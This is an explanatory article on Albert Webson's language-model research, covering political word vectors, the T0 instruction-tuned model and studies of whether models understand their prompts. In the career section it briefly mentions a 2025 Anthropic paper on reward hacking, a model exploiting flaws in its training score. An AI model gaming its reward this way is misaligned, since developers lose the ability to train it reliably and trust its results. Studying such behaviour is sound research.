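# Albert Webson: research on language models at Brown, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

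## Career record and first research on word meaning

Albert Webson is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Webson trained in computer science and philosophy at Brown University and went on to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models. Much of Webson's research is about whether a model that gives the right answer has understood the words in its input or found a shortcut.

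The dated record of Webson's career is sparse but consistent. In *Albert Webson*, an undated biography on the conference-talk site Underline, Webson claims "a CS PhD and a philosophy MA" and names the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick as adviser. Brown University's *PhD Theses* lists the dissertation, *Tuning Language Models to Follow Instructions*, under 2023. While at Brown, Webson also joined BigScience, an open research collaboration, and co-first-authored its 2021 paper on T0, an early model that could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks.

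Two papers from 2023 show Webson's move from Brown to industry. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gives Webson's affiliation as Brown's departments of computer science and philosophy, while *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) gives it as Google DeepMind. An online bibliography, *Albert Webson*, lists at least 22 papers between 2020 and 2025. The latest, from November 2025, comes from Webson's work at Anthropic and concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

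Pavlick's research programme helps explain where Webson began. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* she says that a word has meaning only if there is a concept behind it, so she looks inside neural networks for structures that represent concepts and causally affect what a model writes. She also says that research on "shallow heuristics", simple tricks that let a model imitate understanding, was formative for her as a scientist.

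### The basic terms, in one example

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It uses those probabilities to select the next word or piece of a word, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

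Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one example from Webson, Loo and colleagues, the first sentence states that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second reads "A female rabbit is called a buck". The second does not follow, so the right answer is "no".

The researcher puts the question to a model in a prompt, the text that the model receives. A template supplies the fixed wording and leaves gaps for the sentences of each example: "Given {sentence1} Should we assume that "{sentence2}" is true?" The words that count as answers, here "yes" and "no", are called target words. The test is zero-shot if the prompt contains only the rabbit question, and few-shot if a few solved questions come first. Learning the task from those solved questions, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning.

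Fine-tuning does alter the parameters. Developers train an already trained model further on chosen data, perhaps thousands of sentence pairs with their answers. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning in which the data cover many tasks, all written as instructions. Developers hope the model will then handle instructions for tasks it was not trained on. A researcher can test this by leaving NLI out of the training data, which makes it a held-out task, and asking the rabbit question afterwards. Instruction tuning was new when Webson worked on T0. Zhang, Lou and colleagues, in *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning*, now call it a fundamental part of building models.

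### One group of people, two names

Webson's first listed paper came before all of this and dealt with single words and short phrases. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that the two phrases in the title refer to the same people but express very different politics. They call what a phrase refers to its denotation, and the rest, roughly the attitudes and inferences it prompts, its connotation.

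In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege argued against the simplest theory of meaning, which holds that a phrase means whatever it refers to. He concluded that meaning has a second component besides reference, which he called sense, the way in which words present the thing they refer to. Two sentences modelled on his examples illustrate the argument: "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" and "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens". If meaning were only reference, and the two phrases refer to the same people, the sentences would mean the same thing. But nobody could dispute the first, whereas anyone who says the second takes a side in an argument about immigration.

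The two phrases in the example may not cover exactly the same people, since a child who crossed a border without papers is not a worker. But one matching pair is enough for Frege's argument, and "estate tax" and "death tax" name the same American tax.

Later philosophers disagreed about which component matters more. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke tied meaning to the thing in the world that speakers are causally connected to, regardless of what the speakers have in mind. Defenders of conceptual role semantics, such as Gilbert Harman, tied it to the inferences that a word supports. For example, a listener might infer a crime from "illegal alien" and a missing form from "undocumented worker". Webson and colleagues set out to build software based on two-factor semantics, which keeps both components.

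They worked with word vectors, an older and simpler technology than today's chatbots. A program called word2vec gave each word a list of 300 numbers and adjusted them until they helped predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In political text, the vectors mix what a phrase refers to with which party uses it, because members of a party share a vocabulary as well as a set of topics. In vectors trained on news articles, the terms closest to "government-run healthcare" grouped by party as strongly as by policy. A search engine that relied on such vectors might respond to a query about "taxpayer-funded healthcare" by ranking articles about "totalitarian" schemes and "horror stories" above articles about "affordable healthcare".

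### Splitting one vector into two

The remedy is adversarial training, in which parts of a program work against each other. It has four ingredients.

1. Every word receives two new vectors, one for denotation and one for connotation. The average of its words' vectors stands for a sentence.
2. Small neural networks, called probes, try to guess facts about a sentence from those averages. For each kind of vector, one probe guesses what the sentence is about and another guesses the speaker's party. The probes learn only to guess as well as they can.
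3. The denotation vectors shift so as to help the topic probe and defeat the party probe. Defeat means that the party probe's guess comes out as close as possible to an even split between the parties. The connotation vectors shift the opposite way, to reveal party and hide topic.
4. A last component joins a word's two new vectors and tries to rebuild the original from them.

For the denotation vectors, the quantity to minimise is

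L(D) = σ(error of the topic probe) + σ(KL(party probe's guess, even split))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they match. The sigmoid function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. The connotation vectors have a mirror-image formula, L(C). The rebuilding step adds 1 − cos(rebuilt vector, original vector), where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Training minimises the sum of all three. When the researchers dropped the rebuilding step, the new vectors kept only the features that helped the probes to guess and lost the rest of the words' meaning.

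When training used single-layer probes, a four-layer probe could afterwards recover the supposedly deleted information as well as if none had been deleted. Webson and colleagues therefore trained with four-layer probes. The information is "removed" only in the sense that a four-layer probe cannot recover it, and a deeper probe presumably might.

### What the vectors learned from Congress and the news

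The labels came from two collections of text. One was the Congressional Record, the transcript of speeches in the US Congress, from 1981 to 2011. The team searched it for the short titles of bills, then assumed that a speech naming a bill and the three speeches after it were about that bill. This yielded 381,847 sentences, each labelled with one of 1,029 bills, one of 41 broader policy topics and the speaker's party. The other collection held about 3.2 million sentences from the political pages of 383 news outlets. Each publisher was labelled left, centre or right, but the sentences had no labels for subject matter.

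The news articles and a larger set of 5.7 million sentences from Congress had no denotation labels. For these, the method kept word2vec's original aim of predicting nearby words, removed whatever revealed party, and treated the remainder as denotation. The team acknowledged in the paper that this "feels a bit backward", since Frege began with reference and assigned the leftovers to sense. They had tried software that links names in a text to real-world entities, but the results were too poor to use. The method also used party as a rough stand-in for connotation. Party is one part of what a phrase suggests, and probably works well enough for American politics, but it would capture little of the difference between "thrifty" and "stingy".

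One way to check the result is to count how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours share its label. In the version with topic labels, this showed a clear separation for strongly partisan words. The share of neighbours from the same topic rose from 0.35 in the original vectors to 0.53 in the denotation vectors, and the share from the same party fell from 0.76 to 0.59. In the connotation vectors, the party share reached 0.98 and the topic share dropped to 0.07. The larger set from Congress did worse, with its denotation vectors barely changing on either measure. The paper attributes this to the missing denotation labels. That explains the flat topic share but less obviously the party share, because the news vectors also had no such labels and their party share fell from 0.66 to 0.40.

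The more direct test used pairs of political euphemisms, most of them from a leaked report by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz on which words win over voters. If the method works, the two members of a pair should move closer together as denotation vectors and further apart as connotation vectors. These are the cosine similarities that Webson and colleagues report for two of the pairs:

| Pair | Text and labels | Original similarity | Change in denotation | Change in connotation |
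|---|---|---|---|---|
| undocumented workers / illegal aliens | Congress, bill and party | 0.81 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| | Congress, topic and party | 0.81 | −0.09 | +0.14 |
| | Congress, party only | 0.95 | +0.03 | −1.28 |
| | News, publisher's leaning only | 0.96 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| estate tax / death tax | Congress, bill and party | 0.89 | +0.05 | −0.76 |
| | Congress, topic and party | 0.89 | +0.08 | −0.84 |
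| | Congress, party only | 0.96 | 0.00 | −0.98 |
| | News, publisher's leaning only | 0.93 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

The tax pair behaves almost exactly as the theory predicts. The pair in the paper's title fits less well, and with topic labels it moved the wrong way in both spaces. Across all the pairs, the evidence is much stronger for connotation than for denotation. In the party-only version from Congress, all 13 pairs moved apart in connotation, often by a wide margin, but only 5 held steady or moved closer in denotation. In the news version, 10 of 11 pairs met the prediction on each measure, though the denotation count includes three pairs whose change rounds to zero, and no pair gained more than 0.05. Most pairs started so close together that they had little room to improve.

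Some of the pairs are also doubtful tests of shared denotation. Waterboarding is one of many interrogation methods, and "trickle-down" is a theory about what happens when governments "cut taxes". If two phrases refer to different things, a good denotation vector should keep them apart, but the scoring would count that as a mistake.

### Search results from both sides

The last experiment tested whether denotation vectors could make a search engine show a wider range of political viewpoints. The team began with 12 election issues, such as healthcare and guns, found left-leaning and right-leaning words close to each, and entered those words into Bing's autosuggest. After filtering the results by hand, they had 410 queries, including "anti-choice zealots" and "safe spaces and snowflakes". A standard keyword method picked 5,000 news articles for each query, and a neural network then ranked them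 using the original, denotation or connotation vectors.

Denotation vectors gave more balanced results. With the original vectors, 57% of the top 100 articles for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. The denotation vectors brought the mix close to even. A diversity score that also accounts for rank rose from 0.915 to 0.944.

Search results were much less relevant with the denotation vectors. The researchers judged the top ten results for a sample of ten queries, without knowing which system had produced each result. They rated 78% of the results relevant with the original vectors and 37% with the denotation vectors. Ten queries is a small sample, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers suggest that true denotation labels would have helped, which is possible.

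Lost relevance may explain some of the gain in balance. A search engine that returns more irrelevant articles will drift towards the overall mix of outlets in the collection, which can look like balance. The connotation vectors offer a rough check, because they sort words by party and so should have made the results more one-sided. Instead, their results were more balanced than those of the original vectors. On the Gini index, a measure of unevenness on which lower means more balanced, they scored 0.147 for left-leaning queries and 0.153 for right-leaning ones, against 0.215 and 0.207 for the original vectors. Their relevance had also fallen, to 64%. The denotation vectors still did best on right-leaning queries, at 0.080, so lost relevance may not explain the whole gain. Separating the two effects would require comparing systems that return equally relevant articles, which the experiment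 did not do.

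## T0: training a model on written instructions with BigScience

Webson's next project studied whole instructions instead of single words. It came out of BigScience, which began with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the AI company Hugging Face and French language-processing researchers started BigScience and then opened it to others, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered. They planned to build a large multilingual model and give it to the research community. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project, describes how working groups divided up questions such as the model's design and the engineering needed to train it. That model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters. A BigScience group that studied prompts produced T0 before BLOOM was finished.

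By 2021, researchers knew that GPT-3 could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it to do. The usual explanation was that ordinary text already contains these tasks. A model that learns to predict the next word on a web forum, for example, must learn something about how answers follow questions. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) suspected that some of the text trained the model on tasks quite directly, since many websites simply list trivia questions with their answers. If so, developers might get the same ability from a much smaller model by deliberately training it on such tasks. The team also wanted to know whether training on many different wordings would make a model less sensitive to how a user phrases a request.

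The paper has four joint first authors, and an appendix lists their contributions. Webson reviewed and selected all the training and evaluation datasets, led the analysis of the results, designed the ablation studies (experiments that vary one factor to measure its effect) and co-managed the writing. Victor Sanh and Stephen Bach co-led the prompt group. Sanh also managed the collection of prompts, wrote the code that filled in the templates and ran evaluations, while Bach developed the prompt-writing tool and its guidelines and led the collection effort. Colin Raffel proposed the research direction, trained all the models, named T0 and built the main evaluation system.

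### From a dataset row to a prompt

Research datasets usually store examples as rows of fields, with a number for the right answer. The group built a tool called PromptSource to turn these rows into readable instructions, and Webson co-wrote the paper describing it (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, *PromptSource*, 2022). A contributor writes one template for the input and another for the target, which is the answer the model should produce. The software then fills in both templates with data from each row.

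Here is one row from RTE, an NLI dataset, with a template that came from Webson and Pavlick's own work on prompts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| First sentence (premise) | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. |
| Second sentence (hypothesis) | Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq. |
| Label | 1 |
| Input template | Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? Yes or no? |
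| Answer list | 0 = Yes, 1 = No |
| Finished prompt | Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? |
| Target | No |

The result is a little clumsy because the software inserts the fields unchanged. Another template for the same row, borrowed from the GPT-3 paper, ends with "True or False?", so the target becomes "False".

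The guidelines ruled out computer code and called for prompts that a fluent English speaker new to the task could follow. They otherwise encouraged variety, and contributors were to write five to ten or more prompts for each dataset. Some prompts reversed the task, for instance by asking for a question that would fit a given answer. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions took part. When the T0 paper came out, their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

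### How the team trained and scored T0

T0 started as T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. T5 has two parts, an encoder that reads the whole prompt and a decoder that writes the answer. Its developers first trained it to fill in gaps in web text, a method called masked language modelling, and later trained it more briefly on next-word prediction. The T0 team then fine-tuned it on prompts from P3, training it to produce the target answers but not the prompts.

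The team sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks. It trained T0 on eight of them, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and several kinds of question answering, and held out four:

- NLI
- coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun or a blank refers to
- word sense disambiguation, which means judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences
- sentence completion

The team chose NLI partly because most people can do it without training. It also left the datasets that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation out of T0's training to make the comparison fair.

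To score a multiple-choice question, the team did not ask T0 to write anything. It calculated how likely the model was to produce each permitted answer and took the likeliest one:

score(answer) = log P(first token | prompt) + log P(second token | prompt, first token) + …

A token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.3 and "Yes" a probability of 0.1, its answer counts as "No", even if it would have written something else. The formula doesn't correct for length, so longer answers tend to score lower. This hardly matters for "yes" and "no", but it could matter when the options are whole sentences.

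For each dataset, the team reported the median accuracy across all its prompts. It measured sensitivity to wording with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those accuracies.

### T0 against GPT-3

T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, although the largest GPT-3 was about 16 times its size. These are the median accuracies from 2021, in per cent, for the original T5 and for models trained with increasing numbers of prompts:

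| Dataset | T5, no prompt training | 1 prompt per dataset | 5.7 prompts on average | 8.03 prompts on average (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (NLI) | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| CB (NLI) | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 (NLI) | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (NLI) | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| COPA (completion) | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
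| StoryCloze (completion) | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| WSC (coreference) | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |

The comparison, if anything, favored GPT-3. Its developers had published a score for only one prompt per dataset, whereas T0's figure is a median over all its prompts. When the T0 team ran GPT-3 on RTE with the same ten prompts, the developers' own prompt scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine scored close to chance. The team concluded that T0 could be the more robust of the two. The interquartile range alone would not show this, since GPT-3's was only 1.28 points because it did badly with almost every prompt.

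The team checked whether test sentences had appeared in T5's original training text. They found 0.6% of the second sentences in a sample from ANLI and 5.2% of those in RTE, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". This overlap is too small to explain a rise of almost 30 points on RTE.

The two failures were on Winogrande, which asks which of two options fills a blank, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage. Google researchers working on a similar model had suggested that instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a text. The T0 team retested both datasets without instructions. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on Winogrande only reached 62.2%. The suggestion therefore explains much of the HellaSwag failure but very little of the Winogrande one.

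The team also trained two variants on more datasets. T0+ added those from GPT-3's evaluation, and T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On all but one of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems such as logic puzzles, at least one of the three models beat every available baseline. The models were still unreliable sources of fact. T0++ answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

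### More prompts and more datasets

In the first ablation, the team held the datasets fixed and varied the number of prompts per dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first prompt. On RTE, a single randomly chosen prompt per training dataset accounted for 27 of the 29 points that T0 gained over T5. CB was an exception, and well over half of its gain came from later prompts.

Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between wordings on 7. The last step, to T0's average of 8.03, added the prompts that reversed a task. The paper reports a higher median on 9 datasets and a narrower spread on 8, though its table of scores shows the median rising on only 8. Adding more prompts helped, but less than having any prompts at all. The team took no position on why prompts help, which Webson was investigating separately.

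The second ablation used every available prompt and increased the number of training datasets from 39 (T0) to 49 (T0+) and 55 (T0++). The team compared the models on the five NLI test sets, because NLI was the only one of the four held-out tasks that stayed entirely out of training for all three models. According to the paper's main text, the median score rose on all five test sets at both steps. In the appendix, however, it fell on three of the five at the first step and rose on all five at the second. On RTE, for example, it went from 81.2% to 65.0% and then to 84.8%. T0++ still scored higher than T0 on all five.

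Training on more datasets did not reliably make the model less sensitive to a prompt's wording. The spread of scores across prompts narrowed on one of the five test sets after the first increase in datasets, and on two after the second. This was partly because the model always did badly on some prompts, so the gap widened as it improved on others.

### The disagreement with Google's FLAN study

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues described the Google model, FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 62 datasets with ten templates for each. T0, with less than a tenth of the parameters, did better than FLAN on RTE and CB, about the same on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

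The two teams defined an unseen task differently. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each group of held-out tasks, and when they tested NLI they also removed paraphrase datasets from training because they were too similar. The T0 team kept paraphrase datasets in. They argued that a paraphrase must hold in both directions, whereas NLI tests only one, and when they checked RTE and ANLI by hand they found almost no pairs that were both entailments and paraphrases. This defence is reasonable, but FLAN's test is stricter.

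The main disagreement was about how large a model must be to benefit from instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with five models. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest, at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but hurt it for the other three, at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks. But T0 had only 11 billion parameters, and Sanh and colleagues reported gains even at 3 billion.

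The 3-billion-parameter T0 clearly beat the untrained 11-billion-parameter T5 on five datasets, such as StoryCloze, where it scored 85.1% against 48.9%. On the other six, including all three rounds of ANLI, it was close to guessing. These results contradict a general rule that small models get worse, but they are far from showing that small models learn to handle new tasks in general.

The T0 team offered two possible explanations for the disagreement. One was T5's design and its early training on filling gaps, whereas FLAN's underlying model had only a decoder and had learned by predicting the next word. The other was that T0's prompts varied more in length and style. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions has the user pose as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. This difference in variety might also explain why extra templates made almost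 no difference in Google's experiments.

Another BigScience group soon tested the first idea. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared six combinations of model design and training method, using models with at least 5 billion parameters. Decoder-only models trained on next-word prediction did best before fine-tuning on prompts, but models trained to fill gaps did best afterwards. T5 had been trained to fill gaps, so it was a good starting point for T0. But the finding concerns which models benefit most from this fine-tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that it made some small models worse.

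### BLOOMZ, mT0 and other languages

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended P3 to 46 languages in a multilingual follow-up, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, and called the result xP3. They fine-tuned BLOOM and mT5, a multilingual variant of T5, on xP3 to produce BLOOMZ and mT0, respectively. The paper lists Webson as one of six people who started the project. Niklas Muennighoff built xP3, evaluated all the models and wrote most of the paper.

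BLOOM is a decoder-only model trained on next-word prediction, like the one behind FLAN, and fine-tuning improved its average score on held-out tasks even at 560 million parameters. Small models can therefore benefit without T5's design. This doesn't quite prove that varied prompts made the difference, because the BLOOM models scored near chance before fine-tuning and their scores had little room to fall.

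Fine-tuning on English tasks alone improved BLOOM's performance in other languages, and adding multilingual data improved it further. The models also did better than chance in languages that the developers had not meant to include in BLOOM's original training text, such as Thai, which made up an estimated 0.006% of it. Muennighoff and colleagues conjecture that the models learn skills that aren't specific to any language or task, but they also say a model might beat chance on their natural language inference (NLI) test with little or no understanding of the language.

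The largest BLOOMZ also scored higher on that NLI test with English prompts (53%) than with human translations of them (40%). Adding machine-translated prompts to the training data raised the score on the human translations by about four points and lowered the score on the English originals by about four.

As a side effect of the recipe, the models also learned to be brief, because most of the training targets were short. On programming problems, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM, and its success rate on the first attempt was 12.1%, down from BLOOM's 15.5%. The models translated better when forced to write more. The method used to score T0 on its 11 held-out datasets could not have revealed this brevity, because it only compared the probabilities of ready-made answers.

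## Do language models understand their prompts?

T0's success suggested that the model understood and followed its instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested that idea. A person who saw the two sentences about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and was rewarded for correctly answering 0 or 1, would need many attempts to work out the task. They would need hardly any if someone asked them whether the second sentence must be true given the first. Prompts had similarly sped up learning in language models, and many researchers assumed this was because the models, like people, understood the instructions. If so, a sensible instruction should help a model more than an irrelevant or misleading one.

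### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. They wrote the templates for the main experiments before running those experiments, so that they could not adjust the wording to suit the results.

| Category | What the template does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Describes NLI to a newcomer | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
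| Moderately misleading | Asks for a related task | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading | Asks for an unrelated task | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | Inserts a sentence that has nothing to do with any task | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? |
| Null | Adds no words | {premise} {hypothesis} |

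Webson and Pavlick tested models ranging in size from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with T5, T0 and T0++ in between. The main test was RTE, an NLI dataset, which was suitable because T0 had not been trained on NLI. They also used ANLI, the Winograd pronoun problems and HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that use shortcuts on NLI.

Each model saw between 0 and 256 solved examples, all in the template under test. For most models, "few-shot" here meant fine-tuning on these examples. The exception, GPT-3, learned in context from at most 16 examples, because no more would fit in its prompt. Memory limits restricted the 11-billion-parameter models to 0 or 16 examples.

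### Learning from irrelevant instructions

The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned about as fast when its prompts contained irrelevant remarks about zoning or Japanese soup stock as when they contained proper instructions. After 32 examples, its median accuracy on RTE was 75.5% with instructive templates and 76.0% with irrelevant ones. After 128 examples, the figures were 83.0% and 82.3%. Webson and Pavlick report "no practical difference" between instructive and irrelevant templates for any few-shot model or dataset.

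That claim is a little too strong. After 128 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5 reached 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones, and GPT-3's medians after 16 examples were 65.3% and 61.0%. But irrelevant templates sometimes did better. After four examples, ALBERT scored 63.0% with irrelevant templates and 58.3% with instructive ones. GPT-3's result is the least certain, because cost and OpenAI's usage limits allowed only one run per template.

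Results with misleading templates were less consistent. T0 did better with the moderately misleading ones, while ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 did better with the extremely misleading ones. According to the paper's text, every model did significantly worse with at least one of these two categories than with proper instructions, but the summary table shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5. Models usually did by far the worst with null templates.

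Webson and Pavlick had punctuated the irrelevant templates to match the instructive ones, putting the second sentence in quotation marks and following it with a question mark. When they removed these marks from the irrelevant templates, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse, though T5 did not. A quoted statement followed by a question mark already looks like a request to judge whether the statement is true. The irrelevant templates therefore probably contained a faint hint of the right instruction, which some of the models seem to have used.

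### T0++ with no examples

Without examples, T5, ALBERT and GPT-3 scored only slightly above chance, so the zero-shot comparison relies on T0 and its variants. T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, was the only model that scored significantly higher with instructive templates than with every other category of template.

Webson and Pavlick nevertheless pointed out that T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, about the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would always answer "yes". It would score 52.7%, the share of examples in which the second sentence follows from the first.

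That template was the most successful of the five extremely misleading ones, however. These are T0++'s scores on RTE, in per cent, for the categories that add words:

| Category | Lowest and highest, no examples | Median, no examples | Median, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 77.3 to 86.6 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Moderately misleading | 69.7 to 76.2 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| Extremely misleading | 48.4 to 77.6 | 65.0 | 80.5 |
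| Irrelevant | 48.0 to 72.2 | 50.9 | 82.7 |

With no examples, the wording of the prompt had a large effect on scores. The lowest score in the extreme category came from "Is this French?" T0++ scored 48.4% on NLI with this prompt, and a model that correctly answered "no" every time would score 47.3%. T0++ may have been answering the question as asked, although guessing would give a similar score. After 16 examples, the differences between prompts had almost disappeared.

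The Winograd results are harder to interpret. T0 did about as well when asked whether a pronoun could "rent a car with" someone as when asked whether it referred to that person. But T0's accuracy was exactly 63.46% with five of the eight absurd templates, which suggests that it was giving the same answer to nearly every problem. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how T0 read the question.

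### The answer words mattered more than the question

In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick kept the template fixed and changed the target words. Besides "yes" and "no", they tried near-equivalents such as "agree" and "disagree", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs, in which "no" meant that the second sentence followed from the first.

Swapping "yes" and "no" had a much larger effect than changing the category of template. With ALBERT's best instructive template, the swap lowered median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points after 32 examples. Models also learned much more slowly when arbitrary words replaced "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick count this in the models' favour, since a system that is sensitive to the meaning of "yes" should struggle when the word is used to mean "no".

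They were less happy with two other results. Models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and needed 256 examples to catch up. T0 also learned faster from a template about whether the paragraph started with "the", with the answers "yes" and "no", than from a proper NLI question with the answers "cat" and "dog". They argue that a person would find the second task easier, because it only requires learning which animal stands for which answer. They cite an experiment in which adults, without any verbal instructions, reached 60% accuracy on an arbitrary pairing of this kind within 18 trials. With many arbitrary pairs, the models struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples.

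The comparison with people is rough, because the adults matched shapes to quantities. But the result shows that a model's existing associations with an answer word can affect its answer more than the question does. Webson later studied swapped answers again at Google, using larger models.

### Objections about competence and compliance

Accuracy is an indirect measure of understanding. A person might understand an instruction perfectly and still do no better with it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore the instruction. Webson and Pavlick call these explanations lack of competence and lack of compliance, and they respond to both.

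Webson and Pavlick concede that the zero-shot results of models without instruction tuning are ambiguous, since a model near chance on every template may simply be bad at NLI. But the models did well after a few dozen examples, so inability no longer explains why the templates gave similar results. A subtler objection is that the models never reason about whether one sentence follows from another and rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words. If they could do NLI properly, instructions for the task might start to matter. Webson and Pavlick answer that their models transferred "reasonably well" to HANS, but those results were preliminary and came from ALBERT alone, so they don't rule out this objection.

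Webson and Pavlick address compliance by pointing out that a model that ignored its prompts would score the same with every category of template, whereas null templates and some misleading ones slowed learning. The added words therefore had some effect, but this doesn't show that the models used their meaning, because removing a few punctuation marks also changed the scores. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this and suggest that features of the prompt and the data may interact in complicated ways.

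Another weakness of the few-shot design is that the training examples always rewarded the right NLI answer, regardless of the template. A model that took "Is this grammatically correct?" literally would be wrong on almost half of them, and training would push it towards NLI. A model could therefore learn quickly under a misleading template even if it had understood the template at first and then learned to ignore it. The zero-shot results avoid this problem, and in those T0++ distinguished the categories fairly well.

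Webson and Pavlick published the final version in July 2022. They warn that people may think a model has understood and followed their instructions when it has not, and that this illusion can be "more pernicious than having no instructions at all". In his biography on Underline, Webson, who had helped build T0, called himself "a critic of my own work" and wrote that T0 and GPT-3 "still fall far short of human understanding".

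### What people do with the same prompts

The 2021 argument depended on assumptions about people that nobody had checked until Webson and colleagues did so in 2023. Webson led the project and the writing, and wrote the code for evaluating the models. Alyssa Marie Loo chose the examples, ran the models and analysed the results. Qinan Yu ran the experiments with people, and Pavlick advised.

They collected 597 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and excluded 93 from participants who had finished implausibly fast. They built 194 test items from 22 lightly edited templates and gave each participant only one, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier questions. Each participant then answered four control questions.

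For misleading templates, the researchers chose sentences for which the template's task and NLI had opposite answers. One item used the passage about male and female rabbits and asked whether it had lots of words in common with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer to that question is "yes", but the NLI answer is "no". The researchers could therefore tell from one response which task a participant had done, which they could not do from the original RTE scores.

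People followed misleading instructions. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, they answered that question and so scored 0% on NLI. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on NLI with the same template, which means they ignored the question. Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 came closer to people than the other models, but its behaviour varied widely between templates. Each template had only five items, so the score for any single template is a rough estimate.

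The controls make it unlikely that people scored badly because they couldn't do NLI. The 384 participants who correctly answered both NLI control questions behaved much like the whole group. The 238 who correctly answered both questions on the misleading tasks followed misleading instructions even more strictly.

In the first paper, Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do much worse with irrelevant instructions than with proper ones, but people did NLI anyway. When a complaint about Middle English grammar was inserted between the sentences, people scored 79% and the models scored between 67% and 83%. Webson and colleagues concluded that doing NLI under an irrelevant prompt is "likely more a feature than a bug". They acknowledged that NLI may be an unusually natural default. The quotation marks, the question mark and the choice between "Yes" and "No" probably made it more natural.

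This changes the interpretation of the first paper's best result. T0++ distinguished all the template categories partly because it did so badly with irrelevant templates, and in that respect it was less like a person.

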